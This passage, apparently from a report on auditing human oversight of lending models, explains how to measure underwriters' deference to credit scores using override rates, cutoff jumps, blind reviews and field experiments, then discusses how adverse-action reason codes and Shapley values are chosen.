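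Comparing reviewers can show how a firm's overall override rate came about. Suppose the bank in the example assigns its 1,500 referrals at random to ten underwriters, 150 each. At an override rate of 3 percent, each would reverse four or five recommendations on average, and nearly all would reverse between one and nine if they differed only by chance. If one underwriter made 30 of the 45 overrides, she reversed the model's recommendation in a fifth of her files, while her nine colleagues did so in about 1 percent of theirs.

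The spread is the standard deviation of the reviewers' override rates. An assessor can compare it with the spread that chance would produce, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the overall override rate and n is the number of files per reviewer. Here chance would produce a spread of about 1.4 percentage points, and the actual spread is about 5.7. The comparison works only if the reviewers received similar files. If a bank sends harder files to senior underwriters, their override rates may be high just because the files are harder.

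### The jump at the cutoff

The most informative measure for referred cases compares people whose scores barely differ:

Jump = approval rate just above the cutoff − approval rate just below it

At the bank with a cutoff of 660 and a gray zone from 640 to 679, underwriters see applicants on both sides of the cutoff. People who score 657 and 662 present almost the same risk. An underwriter who gave the recommendation no weight would approve slightly more of the higher scorers, but would have no reason to approve sharply more at 660. Suppose the log shows that she approved 8 of 100 referrals that scored 655 to 659 and 93 of 100 that scored 660 to 664. That jump of 85 percentage points is strong evidence that the recommendation, or a rule tied to it, determined her decision in most of these cases.

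Before attributing the jump to the underwriter's habits, an assessor should check whether the bank's written policy requires a special reason for any approval below 660. If it does, she is following an instruction, and the managers who wrote it bear more of the responsibility.

The comparison must use scores close to the cutoff. Across all the referrals in the example, underwriters approved 3 percent of the applicants the model would have declined and 97 percent of those it would have approved. That 94-point gap does not measure the jump at the cutoff, because it includes people at opposite ends of the gray zone, whose risks may differ considerably. The comparison also fails if staff can move an applicant above the cutoff by changing her data. Counting the applicants at each score can help detect this, since manipulation tends to leave too few just below the cutoff and too many just above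 it.

### Choosing which figure to report

A firm can give very different impressions of the same 10,000 applications without misstating anything. The bank could emphasize human involvement by reporting that underwriters made the final decision on every borderline application, or that they reviewed 891 of the declined applications. It could also report an override rate of 0.45 percent to emphasize discipline. A vendor selling the model might advertise that lenders follow its recommendations 99.55 percent of the time, although most of that agreement came from decisions the bank's system made automatically.

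The bank could also reduce the share of cases no person saw without changing any applicant's outcome. If it sent 3,000 of its automatic approvals to a queue where an underwriter clicked to confirm them, that share would fall from 85 to 55 percent. The override rate on referrals would also fall, from 3 percent to 1 percent, so anyone who tracked both figures would notice that the additional reviews had reversed nothing.

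An assessor can also use override reasons to separate underwriters' judgment from routine application of policy. If 20 of the 45 overrides followed a standing policy rule, underwriters exercised judgment against the model in only 25 cases, or 1.7 percent of referrals. The assessor should therefore ask for counts by recommendation, outcome and override reason, and calculate the rates independently.

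### What US mortgage data record

Outsiders rarely see a lender's log. US mortgages are a partial exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to report data on individual applications. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule (CFPB, 2015) added the applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and automated underwriting result to the required data. An automated underwriting system is a model that gives a recommendation on whether a mortgage meets the standards of a particular loan program. Lenders began reporting the new fields with their 2018 data.

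The public version omits the fields most useful here. Under the policy published in the Federal Register (2019), the CFPB withholds the credit score, the automated underwriting result, the dates of application and decision, the property address, the loan number and the loan originator's identifier. Without them, nobody outside government and the lender can calculate override rates, processing times or differences between loan originators.

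The public HMDA data include reasons for denial and the names of the scoring model and underwriting system. NCRC's *Comment Letter on Public Dissemination of HMDA Data*, from a coalition of community lending advocates, argued that analysts could use these fields to look for models associated with unusual patterns of denial. Such a pattern could justify asking a regulator to investigate, but it can't show whether a lender followed the automated recommendation in a given case.

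In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential data to compare lenders' decisions with automated recommendations for nearly 9 million applications in 2018 and 2019. They covered standard 30-year fixed-rate loans that lenders had run through one of the three main government-related systems, and left out withdrawn and incomplete applications. Many small lenders are also missing because they are exempt from reporting the new fields.

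Lenders denied 10 percent of the applications, while the systems recommended against 6 percent. The two disagreed in 9 percent of cases. Lenders denied about 7 percent of the applications that the systems recommended approving, and approved about 40 percent of those that the systems recommended against.

Lenders and systems agreed on 91 percent of decisions. Because denials are uncommon, they would have agreed about 85 percent of the time even if they had made unrelated decisions at the same denial rates. Kappa is only about 0.4, far below the 0.94 in the credit card example.

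This is good evidence that mortgage lenders do not simply carry out the systems' recommendations, but much weaker evidence that individual underwriters exercise judgment. As Bhutta and colleagues explain, many lenders add their own requirements, called overlays, to the program's standards, and software can apply an overlay as easily as a person can. Lenders also deny loans when they can't verify an applicant's income or when an appraisal comes in low, and the system may not have had this information when it ran. However, an underwriter might approve an applicant despite the system's recommendation if she gives a good explanation for a blemish on her credit history.

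Differences between lenders suggest that company policy matters a great deal. Among the 100 largest lenders, the strictest third were an estimated 13 percentage points more likely than the most lenient third to deny White applicants with similar recorded characteristics. Lenders that were strict with White applicants were also strict with Black applicants. A consistent difference of this size looks more like the result of managers setting standards than of underwriters judging files one by one.

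The study mainly examined discrimination, and its results illustrate why the direction of overrides matters. The underwriting systems cannot use race, but lenders denied Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same recommendation and similar finances, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. The gap appeared both among applicants the systems had accepted and among those they had rejected. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues kept the estimate of 1 to 2 points and concluded that risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the gap.

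### What supervisors ask about overrides

Bank supervisors have mostly worried about too many overrides. The FDIC expects management to use them "with considerable caution" if the scoring system predicts losses well, and compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff. It accepts a temporary rise in overrides while staff gain confidence in a new system. Its examiners review the number and types of overrides, check that management reads the override reports and tracks how the loans perform, and assess any effect on the quality of the bank's lending.

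Tracking loan performance can also help an assessor judge whether the reviewers improved on the model's decisions. If loans that underwriters approved below the cutoff perform as well as loans just above it, the underwriters probably noticed something the model didn't account for. An assessor can't check high-side overrides this way, because declined applicants have no record of repaying the loan.

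The FDIC also lists extremely low or nonexistent exception volumes as a warning sign, because a bank with no exceptions may have a policy too vague to violate, rather than because of concern about rubber-stamping. For examiners looking into delegation, it matters more that the guidance encourages low override rates, so a reviewer who rarely departs from the model may be doing what her bank thinks its regulator wants.

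The newest guidance is less specific. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC in April, covers validation, monitoring and documentation, but its sections on model use and governance do not mention overrides. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and systems that run on fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it may not cover a traffic-light system like the one at the German banks. The OCC announced that the agencies would seek comments on banks' use of AI.

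### Editing the inputs until the score passes

A log can record every final decision accurately and still mislead an assessor about how people influenced those decisions. The clearest evidence comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank. The bank's loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's data and request a new score, and part of their pay depended on how much they lent.

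The loan officers ran 442,255 scoring trials, or 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. Twenty percent of all trials fell below the cutoff, but only 13 percent of final trials did. The researchers could see the difference because one risk management system had archived every trial, generally without the officers' knowledge.

In one case from May 2009, a customer applied for €4,000. The loan officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, and the system returned a rating of 12. Lower ratings were better at this bank, and the cutoff was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the application manually and corrected the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer then changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked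 the loan.

Some new trials corrected genuine mistakes, but Berg and colleagues found that extra trials became more common just beyond the cutoff, and that this pattern moved when the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009. A one standard deviation increase in the number of trials was also associated with a 10 to 15 percent increase in the default rate, and the increase was larger when officers ran the trials in quick succession. Correcting honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

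This bank's official records would show no overrides, complete agreement and a kappa of 1. An assessor could easily conclude that the model had made every decision, although loan officers had helped some applicants qualify. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) reported that manipulation was widespread and had reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

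To detect this, an assessor needs every score for each application, the time between scores, and the entries that changed. Repeated changes that all favor the applicant deserve closer attention, especially if the pay slips and statements in the file don't support them.

### Cases that never reach the log

The decision log can also miss people who drop out before applying. A mortgage lender may check a prospective borrower's credit and stated income, directly or through its website, and then discourage her from applying. Bhutta and colleagues compared credit checks with formal applications among existing mortgage borrowers in mid-2020. They found far fewer applications per check among people with low scores, which is consistent with lenders discouraging the riskiest borrowers at this stage, though some of those people may have changed their minds on their own.

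Cases missing from the log distort these measures. In the credit card example, the log might omit 1,000 people whom an online tool turned away before they applied. If they were added to the 10,000 logged applications, the share of cases no person saw would rise from 85 to 86 percent, and the share of refusals no underwriter saw would rise from 77 to 82 percent. An assessor can look for missing cases by comparing the number of applications in the log with the number of credit checks the lender bought or the number of forms people started on its website.

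### Limits on overrides

A cap on overrides can make a bank's reviewers appear to agree with the model more than they do. An undated answer on the trade website BankersOnline describes a rumor that examiners, at least at the OCC, became suspicious when a lender overrode more than 10 percent of scores, but it says the figure does not appear in the examination procedures. This is weak evidence of what examiners did, but a compliance department that believed the rumor might well have set a limit.

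An underwriter who has used up her override allowance has to follow the recommendation even if she disagrees with it, and the log will record agreement. If a cap has this effect, overrides should fall toward the end of each month or quarter and rise again when the count resets. Targets can produce similar seasonal patterns. Berg and colleagues report that low-performing loan officers at the European bank manipulated more toward the end of the year.

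A minimum quota would distort the log in the opposite direction. A firm that wanted to show human involvement could tell reviewers to reverse at least 3 percent of recommendations, and the reviewers could meet that target with small, harmless changes. An assessor should ask for performance targets and staff instructions along with the log, and check how much money was at stake in the overridden cases.

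### Notes that nobody wrote

If a reviewer's note comes from a template, it may prove only that she chose an item from a menu, even though notes often look like the best proof that she thought about a case. Firms use standard wording to keep their reasons consistent, so it is not suspicious in itself. A more useful check is to remove names and amounts from the notes, count how many are identical, and see whether the remaining text includes any fact that came from the file and not from the model's output.

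Language models make this check less reliable because they can write a different, detailed note for every case. Lenders and insurers do not publish how many review notes a language model drafted, so an assessor has to find this out firm by firm. Bank examiners get little help from the 2026 model guidance, which leaves such tools to each bank's general controls.

The log can help identify some of these notes. Suppose a claims handler's note discusses a range-of-motion measurement on page 14 of a physiotherapist's report, but the log shows she never opened the report. She may have read a copy elsewhere, or a summary tool may have supplied the detail. The tool's records should include its draft of the note, the time the draft appeared and any changes she made. If she saved a 300-word draft unchanged four seconds after it appeared, the note is poor evidence that she reviewed the claim.

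## Telling deference from agreement

Suppose two underwriters review the same 100 referrals and both follow the model's recommendation in the same 97, so the bank's log looks the same for both. The first would have made the same decisions without seeing the score. The second would have disagreed with the model in 20 files, but she gave way in 17 of them after seeing its recommendation.

A decision log can't separate deference from agreement because it records only what each underwriter did after seeing the score, while deference depends on what she would have done without it. The override rate and kappa are calculated from the log, so they have the same limit. Activity data can show that a reviewer had no chance to form a view, but someone who reads every page may still defer to the score. A jump in approvals at the score cutoff is the best evidence available from a log, but it covers only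 applicants who scored near the cutoff.

An assessor therefore needs decisions that reviewers made without the score, or with a different one.

### Estimating deference with a blind review

To run a blind review, an auditor can draw a random sample of closed referrals and ask underwriters to decide them again without the model's output. The auditor has to remove the score, the recommendation, the reason codes, the original outcome and any note that mentions them. The underwriters should follow the same written guidelines that applied to the original decisions, and no underwriter should receive a file they have already decided.

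Suppose the blind reviewers agree with the model in 80 percent of cases, while reviewers who see the score agree in 97 percent. The share of would-be disagreements that disappeared is:

(0.97 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.85

Without seeing the score, reviewers would have disagreed with the model on 20 of every 100 files. When they could see it, they disagreed on only 3, so 17 of the 20 disagreements (85 percent) disappeared.

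This calculation assumes that seeing the score never turns agreement into disagreement. That can happen if a reviewer distrusts the model or has to meet a quota of overrides. If the score turned one of the 80 agreements into a disagreement, then 18 of the original 20 disagreements must have disappeared to leave a total of 3. If it created all 3, then all 20 of the original ones must have disappeared. So when the assumption fails, the true share lies between 85 and 100 percent.

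The precision of the estimate also depends on sample size. With 200 blind files, the 80 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, which puts the share of vanished disagreements between about 79 and 88 percent. At 20 minutes per file, the review would take underwriters about 67 hours.

Underwriters may take less care over closed files because nobody's loan depends on the answer. Careless decisions would lower the blind agreement rate and make deference look more common than it is. The auditor can check for this by giving each file to two underwriters. If they agree with each other in only 82 percent of cases, much of their disagreement with the model probably reflects ordinary inconsistency between people. In that case, seeing the score may have made their decisions more consistent without overriding any firm judgment.

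The formula works for yes-or-no recommendations. When an insurance tool forecasts a number, the reviewer can record her own estimate before she sees the forecast, and the assessor can measure how far she moved:

Shift toward the forecast = (first estimate − final decision) ÷ (first estimate − forecast)

If a nurse reviewing a claim first estimates that a patient needs 20 days of care, then sees a forecast of 12 days and approves 13, she has moved seven-eighths of the way to the forecast.

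### When changing one's mind is sensible

An underwriter who changes her mind after seeing a well-tested score may be right to do so, because the score is evidence. Deference includes both sensible changes like this and thoughtless ones, so the 85 percent figure is not in itself a criticism of the reviewers.

To judge whether reviewers deferred to the model sensibly, an assessor has to know which disagreements they dropped, not just how many. Suppose two reviewers would each have disagreed with the model in the same 20 files, and the model was right in 15 of them and wrong in 5. Each reviewer deferred in 17 files.

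| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way, model right | 15 | 12 |
| Gave way, model wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Kept her own view, model right | 0 | 3 |
| Kept her own view, model wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Each reviewer would have been correct in only 5 of these files without the score, so seeing it helped both. But Reviewer A could tell when to overrule the model, while Reviewer B followed it in every file where it was wrong.

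Lenders rarely have the data to fill in such a table, because they don't learn whether a declined applicant would have repaid. An auditor can instead use test files for which the written guidelines clearly require one outcome.

### Other designs, and what each one costs

An assessor who can't run a blind review, or doubts its results, has three other options.

| Design | What the assessor compares | Main cost | Ethical limit |
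|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Decisions made without the score, and the model's recommendations | Reviewers' time; removing every trace of the score | More people read private files, and the firm should correct any wrongful refusal they find |
| Random withholding | The same reviewers' decisions with and without the score | Some decisions lose useful evidence | No applicant should lose a loan or treatment because chance hid the score |
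| Randomly altered recommendations | Decisions on similar files that carry different recommendations | Building realistic test files; possible loss of staff trust | No real applicant should receive an outcome based on a false score |
| Before and after the model | Agreement with the model in files from both periods | Rescoring old files; ruling out other changes | Little new risk to applicants, but the firm must keep and reuse their personal data |

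Random withholding avoids the problem of careless answers because the reviewers are deciding real cases. The bank hides the score in a random sample of referrals, say one in ten, and applies the same formula to the two agreement rates. To protect applicants, the bank can have a colleague check each of these decisions against the score before it sends the outcome. The assessor would then use the reviewer's original decision.

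The most direct way to apply the score test is to alter the recommendation and keep the rest of the file the same. Suppose an auditor prepares 50 test files that each contain a clear reason to approve, and puts a false recommendation to decline on 25 of them at random. If an underwriter approves 24 of the 25 files with a correct recommendation but only 9 of the 25 with a false one, the false recommendations cut her approval rate from 96 to 36 percent. A careful reviewer should have overridden them, so this design also helps separate thoughtless deference from sensible updating. It requires some deception, though, so the firm should at least tell staff in advance that test files may appear in their queues.

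Comparing decisions from before and after the model's introduction is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. The assessor runs old applications through the model to see how often reviewers' decisions matched its output before they could see it. If agreement rose from 80 to 97 percent after the model was introduced, the formula again gives 85 percent, but that estimate is valid only if nothing else changed.

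When a lender introduces a model, other things usually change at the same time. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have made them with the model's recommendation in front of them. For the third period, the company hired new loan officers and began lending to a wider range of clients, partly because the government had capped interest rates. Any difference between the officers' decisions in the first and third periods could therefore come from the staff, the clients or the cap instead of the model.

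### Experiments that withheld the score or made it easier to change

The closest thing to a blind review in the lending research is an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to very small businesses. In *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) studied credit committees in eight pilot branches. Each committee included the loan officer who had gathered the applicant's information, the branch manager and one or two other credit specialists. The score estimated the applicant's chance of default using only information already in the file.

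When a committee began discussing an application, a research assistant drew a random number to assign the application to one of three groups. In one group, the committee never saw the score. In another, it saw the score before the discussion. In the third, it recorded an interim decision, then saw the score and could revise that decision.

Committees without the score approved or rejected 89 percent of applications, and either sent the rest to a regional manager or asked the loan officer for more information. Committees with access to the score decided a share of applications themselves that was 4.6 percentage points higher. Before seeing the score, committees that knew it was coming already decided 3.9 points more than committees that would never see it, and the difference rose to only 5.2 points afterward. Paravisini and Schoar therefore attribute 75 percent of the increase to the expectation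 of a score. They argue that loan officers know more about an applicant than their colleagues do, and have less room to exploit that advantage when everyone is about to see the score.

The committees at BancaMia mostly kept to their interim decisions after seeing the score. They had changed the requested loan amount in 81.8 percent of applications before seeing it, and made a further change in 22.8 percent afterward. This is fairly good evidence that they did not defer heavily to the score. But the score only estimated the chance of default, so the committees had no recommended loan amount to adopt.

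The experiment also exposes a weakness in one form of blind review, in which a firm asks reviewers to record a first judgment on live cases and then shows them the score. Reviewers who know the score is coming may make a different first judgment than they would have made without any model. To learn what reviewers would do without a model, an assessor also needs a group that never sees the score. Recording a first judgment need not take much time. Committees at BancaMia spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 0.8 minutes more when one was available, and recording an interim decision did not add a statistically significant amount of time.

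Reviewers may also agree with a model because disagreeing is difficult. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a field experiment with 428 trade creditors, companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. On November 30, 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of these lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

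Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, but their employers' controls limited how far, and some had to follow it strictly. After the change, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18 percent more among lenders with the slider than among the others. This is good evidence that some of the earlier agreement reflected constraints rather than persuasion. The comparison doesn't isolate the slider's effect, because the lenders who received it also got an email and a webinar invitation, both encouraging them to use their private information.

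The two experiments differed in what they told participants. BancaMia's loan officers attended a workshop that explained the three groups and how the researchers would assign applications to them. The trade creditors did not know they were in an experiment, although it could raise or lower their customers' credit limits. Costello and colleagues applied to their university's ethics board, which told them it did not regulate the research. A lender planning a similar test can't count on an outside board to protect its applicants.

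Some reviewers hardly respond to a model. Carter and Hersh, in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, found that senior managers at a large bank were more reluctant than others to trust a model's predictions about loans. *Managers versus Machines*, a 2020 version of this research, found that most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing the predictions. Carter and Hersh also found that trust in the model was higher for more complex loans. If that pattern is common, a blind review of simple files would underestimate deference in difficult ones.

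### Whether discretion improves lending

Whether reviewers decide independently of a model is a separate question from whether they make better decisions than it does. A reviewer who judges each case independently can earn the bank less than one who always follows the score. The evidence that human review improves outcomes is mixed, though firms often defend it on that ground.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports the largest experiment, in which one of the ten largest US auto lenders randomly assigned about 2 million loan applications, half to an automated system and half to human underwriters. About 140,000 loans resulted. The automated system's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8 percent. The system also charged borrowers about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so its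 higher profit did not come only from better predictions.

This experiment compares underwriters with a machine that could replace them. It doesn't measure deference, because the underwriters did not review the machine's recommendations. Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the underwriters used the lender's written guidelines to put each loan in a risk tier, while the machine calculated risk with an equation.

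*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports more favorable results for people who work with a model. Evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together under four conditions, which varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Evaluators were more likely to disagree at the right time when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation.

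Arizona State University's 2026 article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* is an interview with Lu about the same paper, so an assessor should not count it as a second study. The article's introduction suggests that loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI, but Lu explains in the interview that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the AI's reasons. He adds that the gains came from correcting a small number of errors, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the reasons made overrides more accurate without greatly increasing disagreement.

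In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators did best with both rich information and the machine's explanations. The paper shares two authors and several design features with *The Power of Disagreement*, so an assessor should check whether the data overlap before treating it as independent support.

At the Chinese small-business lender, the average effect of human judgment is close to zero. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers lent more than the model recommended, for longer and at lower interest rates:

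| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model. In the 2026 slides, the officers' decisions improved profit on 57 percent of loans, and the average gain was 0.2 percent of the amount lent. But in the December 2025 version, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported an average loss of about 0.5 percent.

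One reason may be that they changed how they treated applicants the model would have refused. The earlier calculation used the high interest rate the model had suggested for those loans. The later one assumes the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, which was generally lower and makes the officers look better. Because such an assumption can turn a loss into a gain, the average is weak evidence either way, and the differences between loans are more informative.

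### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because they compare different things. An underwriter who does worse than a model when working alone can still improve the model's decisions by correcting a few of its mistakes, so the auto loan results and *The Power of Disagreement* can both be right.

The benefit of human discretion also depends heavily on whether people have soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a data field. Among the trade creditors, lenders with the slider had better credit risk than those without it only for private companies with no public financial statements or social media accounts. At the Chinese lender, officers meet each applicant online for about half an hour. They added more profit when their notes mentioned relatives willing to support the borrower, or explained a lawsuit or an odd pattern of cash flow.

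An adviser at a German bank gave Züger and colleagues an example of such a fact. A man had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily last until then, but the bank's system treated him as having no income. The auto lender's underwriters probably had fewer chances to learn facts like this, because the company acquired its loans through dealerships.

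Soft information can also mislead. Another German adviser described colleagues who turned down a business because one of the bank's borrowers in the same sector had once defaulted. That decision would count as independent judgment in a blind review, though it might be a poor one.

Incentives can lead reviewers to use their discretion badly. The auto lender required special approval and a higher interest rate for loans of more than 125 percent of the car's value. Its underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan, so they had a reason to favor risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could offer a lower rate. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. Trade creditors also took on more credit risk with customers that other lenders were competing for, but their future sales to those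 customers rose. If a study measured only defaults, this would look like a failure of judgment, though the creditors may have considered the sales worth the risk.

In July 2024, partway through the study, the Chinese lender changed its incentives to give the default rate on an officer's loans the same weight as the number of loans approved. Before the change, the company earned less on loans that officers made to people from their own hometown, by about 1.6 percent of the amount lent. Afterward, the estimated loss was 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. But losses on loans that officers approved while lagging behind their colleagues grew from 0.6 to 0.9 percent. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

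Pay can also affect what reviewers choose to look at. In the *Preference for Explainable AI* experiment, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalized women or people who weren't White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. An assessor who finds that reviewers rarely opened the explanation screen should therefore ask how the firm paid them.

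Fear of blame may have a similar effect. Züger and colleagues suggest that staff who face serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. They also found that some people involved in lending greatly overestimated what their bank's system could do, which could make them trust it too much. Both are plausible causes of deference, but the interviews can't show how often they lead staff to defer. A bank could test them by comparing blind and ordinary decisions before and after a change in how it treats mistakes.

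The results also depend on which cases reach a person. In the *Management Science* version of their auto loan study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for automating easy loans and referring hard ones to underwriters. Referral makes more sense if the underwriters can get information the model doesn't have, and a loan being difficult doesn't guarantee that they can.

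Khoei (2026) proposes that underwriters are also worth keeping because models may fail when an unexpected shock makes their training data a poor guide. She tests this idea using the effect of COVID-19 on auto lending. If she is right, an experiment run in ordinary times could undervalue human review.

Selection affects the Chinese results most severely. The model had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans in the sample, so the officers who approved them clearly were not just following it. But the sample contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law does not allow the company to keep information about rejected applications, so the 61 percent is a share of approvals, not the rate at which officers overrode the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing cases don't affect their comparison of profits, because officers rarely refused a loan the model had approved, so most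 of the missing applicants were people whom both had rejected. Those applicants matter most for a finding about who decided, and the company no longer has files that could show whether an officer judged their cases or simply accepted the model's refusal.

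## What reason codes show about the model

Unlike the Chinese lender, a US creditor must keep its files on declined applicants for a time. If it used a scoring model, those files normally contain reason codes. The codes explain why the score was low, but because they may be the only explanation on file, readers can mistake them for the lender's reasons for refusing. Even as an explanation of the score, they depend on how the lender set up the software that selects them.

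### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B's notice rules, says that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." If the refusal is based on a scoring system, the lender may name only factors in that system and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

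It also describes two acceptable methods for choosing them. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

Shortfall = comparison group's average points − applicant's points

A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the cutoff, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

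Suppose a bank's scorecard has four factors and a cutoff of 255. Two of the factors are utilization, which is the share of her credit limits that an applicant is using, and inquiries, which are lenders' recent checks of her credit report. An applicant scores 205, so the bank declines her.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
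| Utilization | 40 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Delinquencies | 90 | 105 | 15 | 135 | 45 |
| File age | 30 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Inquiries | 45 | 48 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 205 | 258 | 53 | 325 | 120 |

The applicant's leading reason for refusal is utilization if the bank compares her with people near the cutoff, but delinquencies if it compares her with all applicants. Her file, her score and the refusal are the same in both cases. People who barely pass tend to have some late payments too, so hers stand out less among them.

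The comparison with people near the cutoff is more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify next time, because it shows how she differs from those who narrowly qualified. It doesn't show how much she has to improve. If she raised her utilization points to the near-cutoff average, she would score 235. If she then did the same for delinquencies, she would reach 250, and she would still need the extra 5 points for file age to pass.

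The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, without defining the term. Since the two approved methods can produce different leading reasons, lenders have considerable room in choosing which reasons to report. Lenders may also calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so a bank could be comparing today's applicants with people who applied years ago. To check a code, an assessor needs both the scorecard and the table of averages the bank was using that day, and can then do the check with a few subtractions.

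### Shapley values

The two methods date from 1982, according to the CFPB's archived blog post *Innovation spotlight*. In the post, the agency acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to apply the methods to current AI models, and asked for ideas on choosing reasons and on the accuracy of explanation software. It later added a warning that the post described the notice requirements incompletely and that those requirements apply equally to every technology.

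Lenders face this difficulty because a machine-learning model may have no separate points for utilization. High utilization might add a lot of risk for someone with a short credit history and very little for someone with a long one. A common solution is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among the factors that jointly produced it. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

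φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *d* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that does not include *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output for a hypothetical applicant who has the real applicant's values for the factors in *S* and baseline values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in output when factor *i* switches from its baseline value to the real applicant's value. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the factors could switch. The Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's output for the real applicant and its output for the baseline.

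The order makes no difference in a points scorecard, because each factor always adds the same points. The Shapley values are therefore the shortfalls in the table above with the opposite sign, so both Regulation B methods are special cases of this calculation.

The order matters when factors interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency separately adds 3, and inquiries add 2.5. Higher log odds mean more risk.

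If utilization switches before credit history, its contribution is 0, and if it switches afterward, its contribution is 4. Its average is 2, the same as credit history's, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower her risk by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If her credit report had that figure wrong, she would have no reason to look for the error.

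Ranking factors by how much improving each one alone would lower the risk doesn't solve the problem. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a model might add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving only one wouldn't remove the penalty, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline serves the same purpose as the comparison group in the scorecard example. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for writing adverse-action notices that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later included in a patent application. The procedure combines related variables into factors and calculates Shapley values using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. The Wells Fargo researchers discussed several possible profiles, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the declined applicant, and illustrated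 the procedure with a profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every variable.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile near the boundary because, they argue, a notice should explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it. The first Regulation B method also uses people who barely passed. The argument is sensible, but a lender must still choose among the many different people who barely pass.

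In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit records and trained a model made of many decision trees, with a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20 percent. In each of five simulations, they explained 400 declined applications by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. They drew the 50 at random in one version, and in the other took those whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant.

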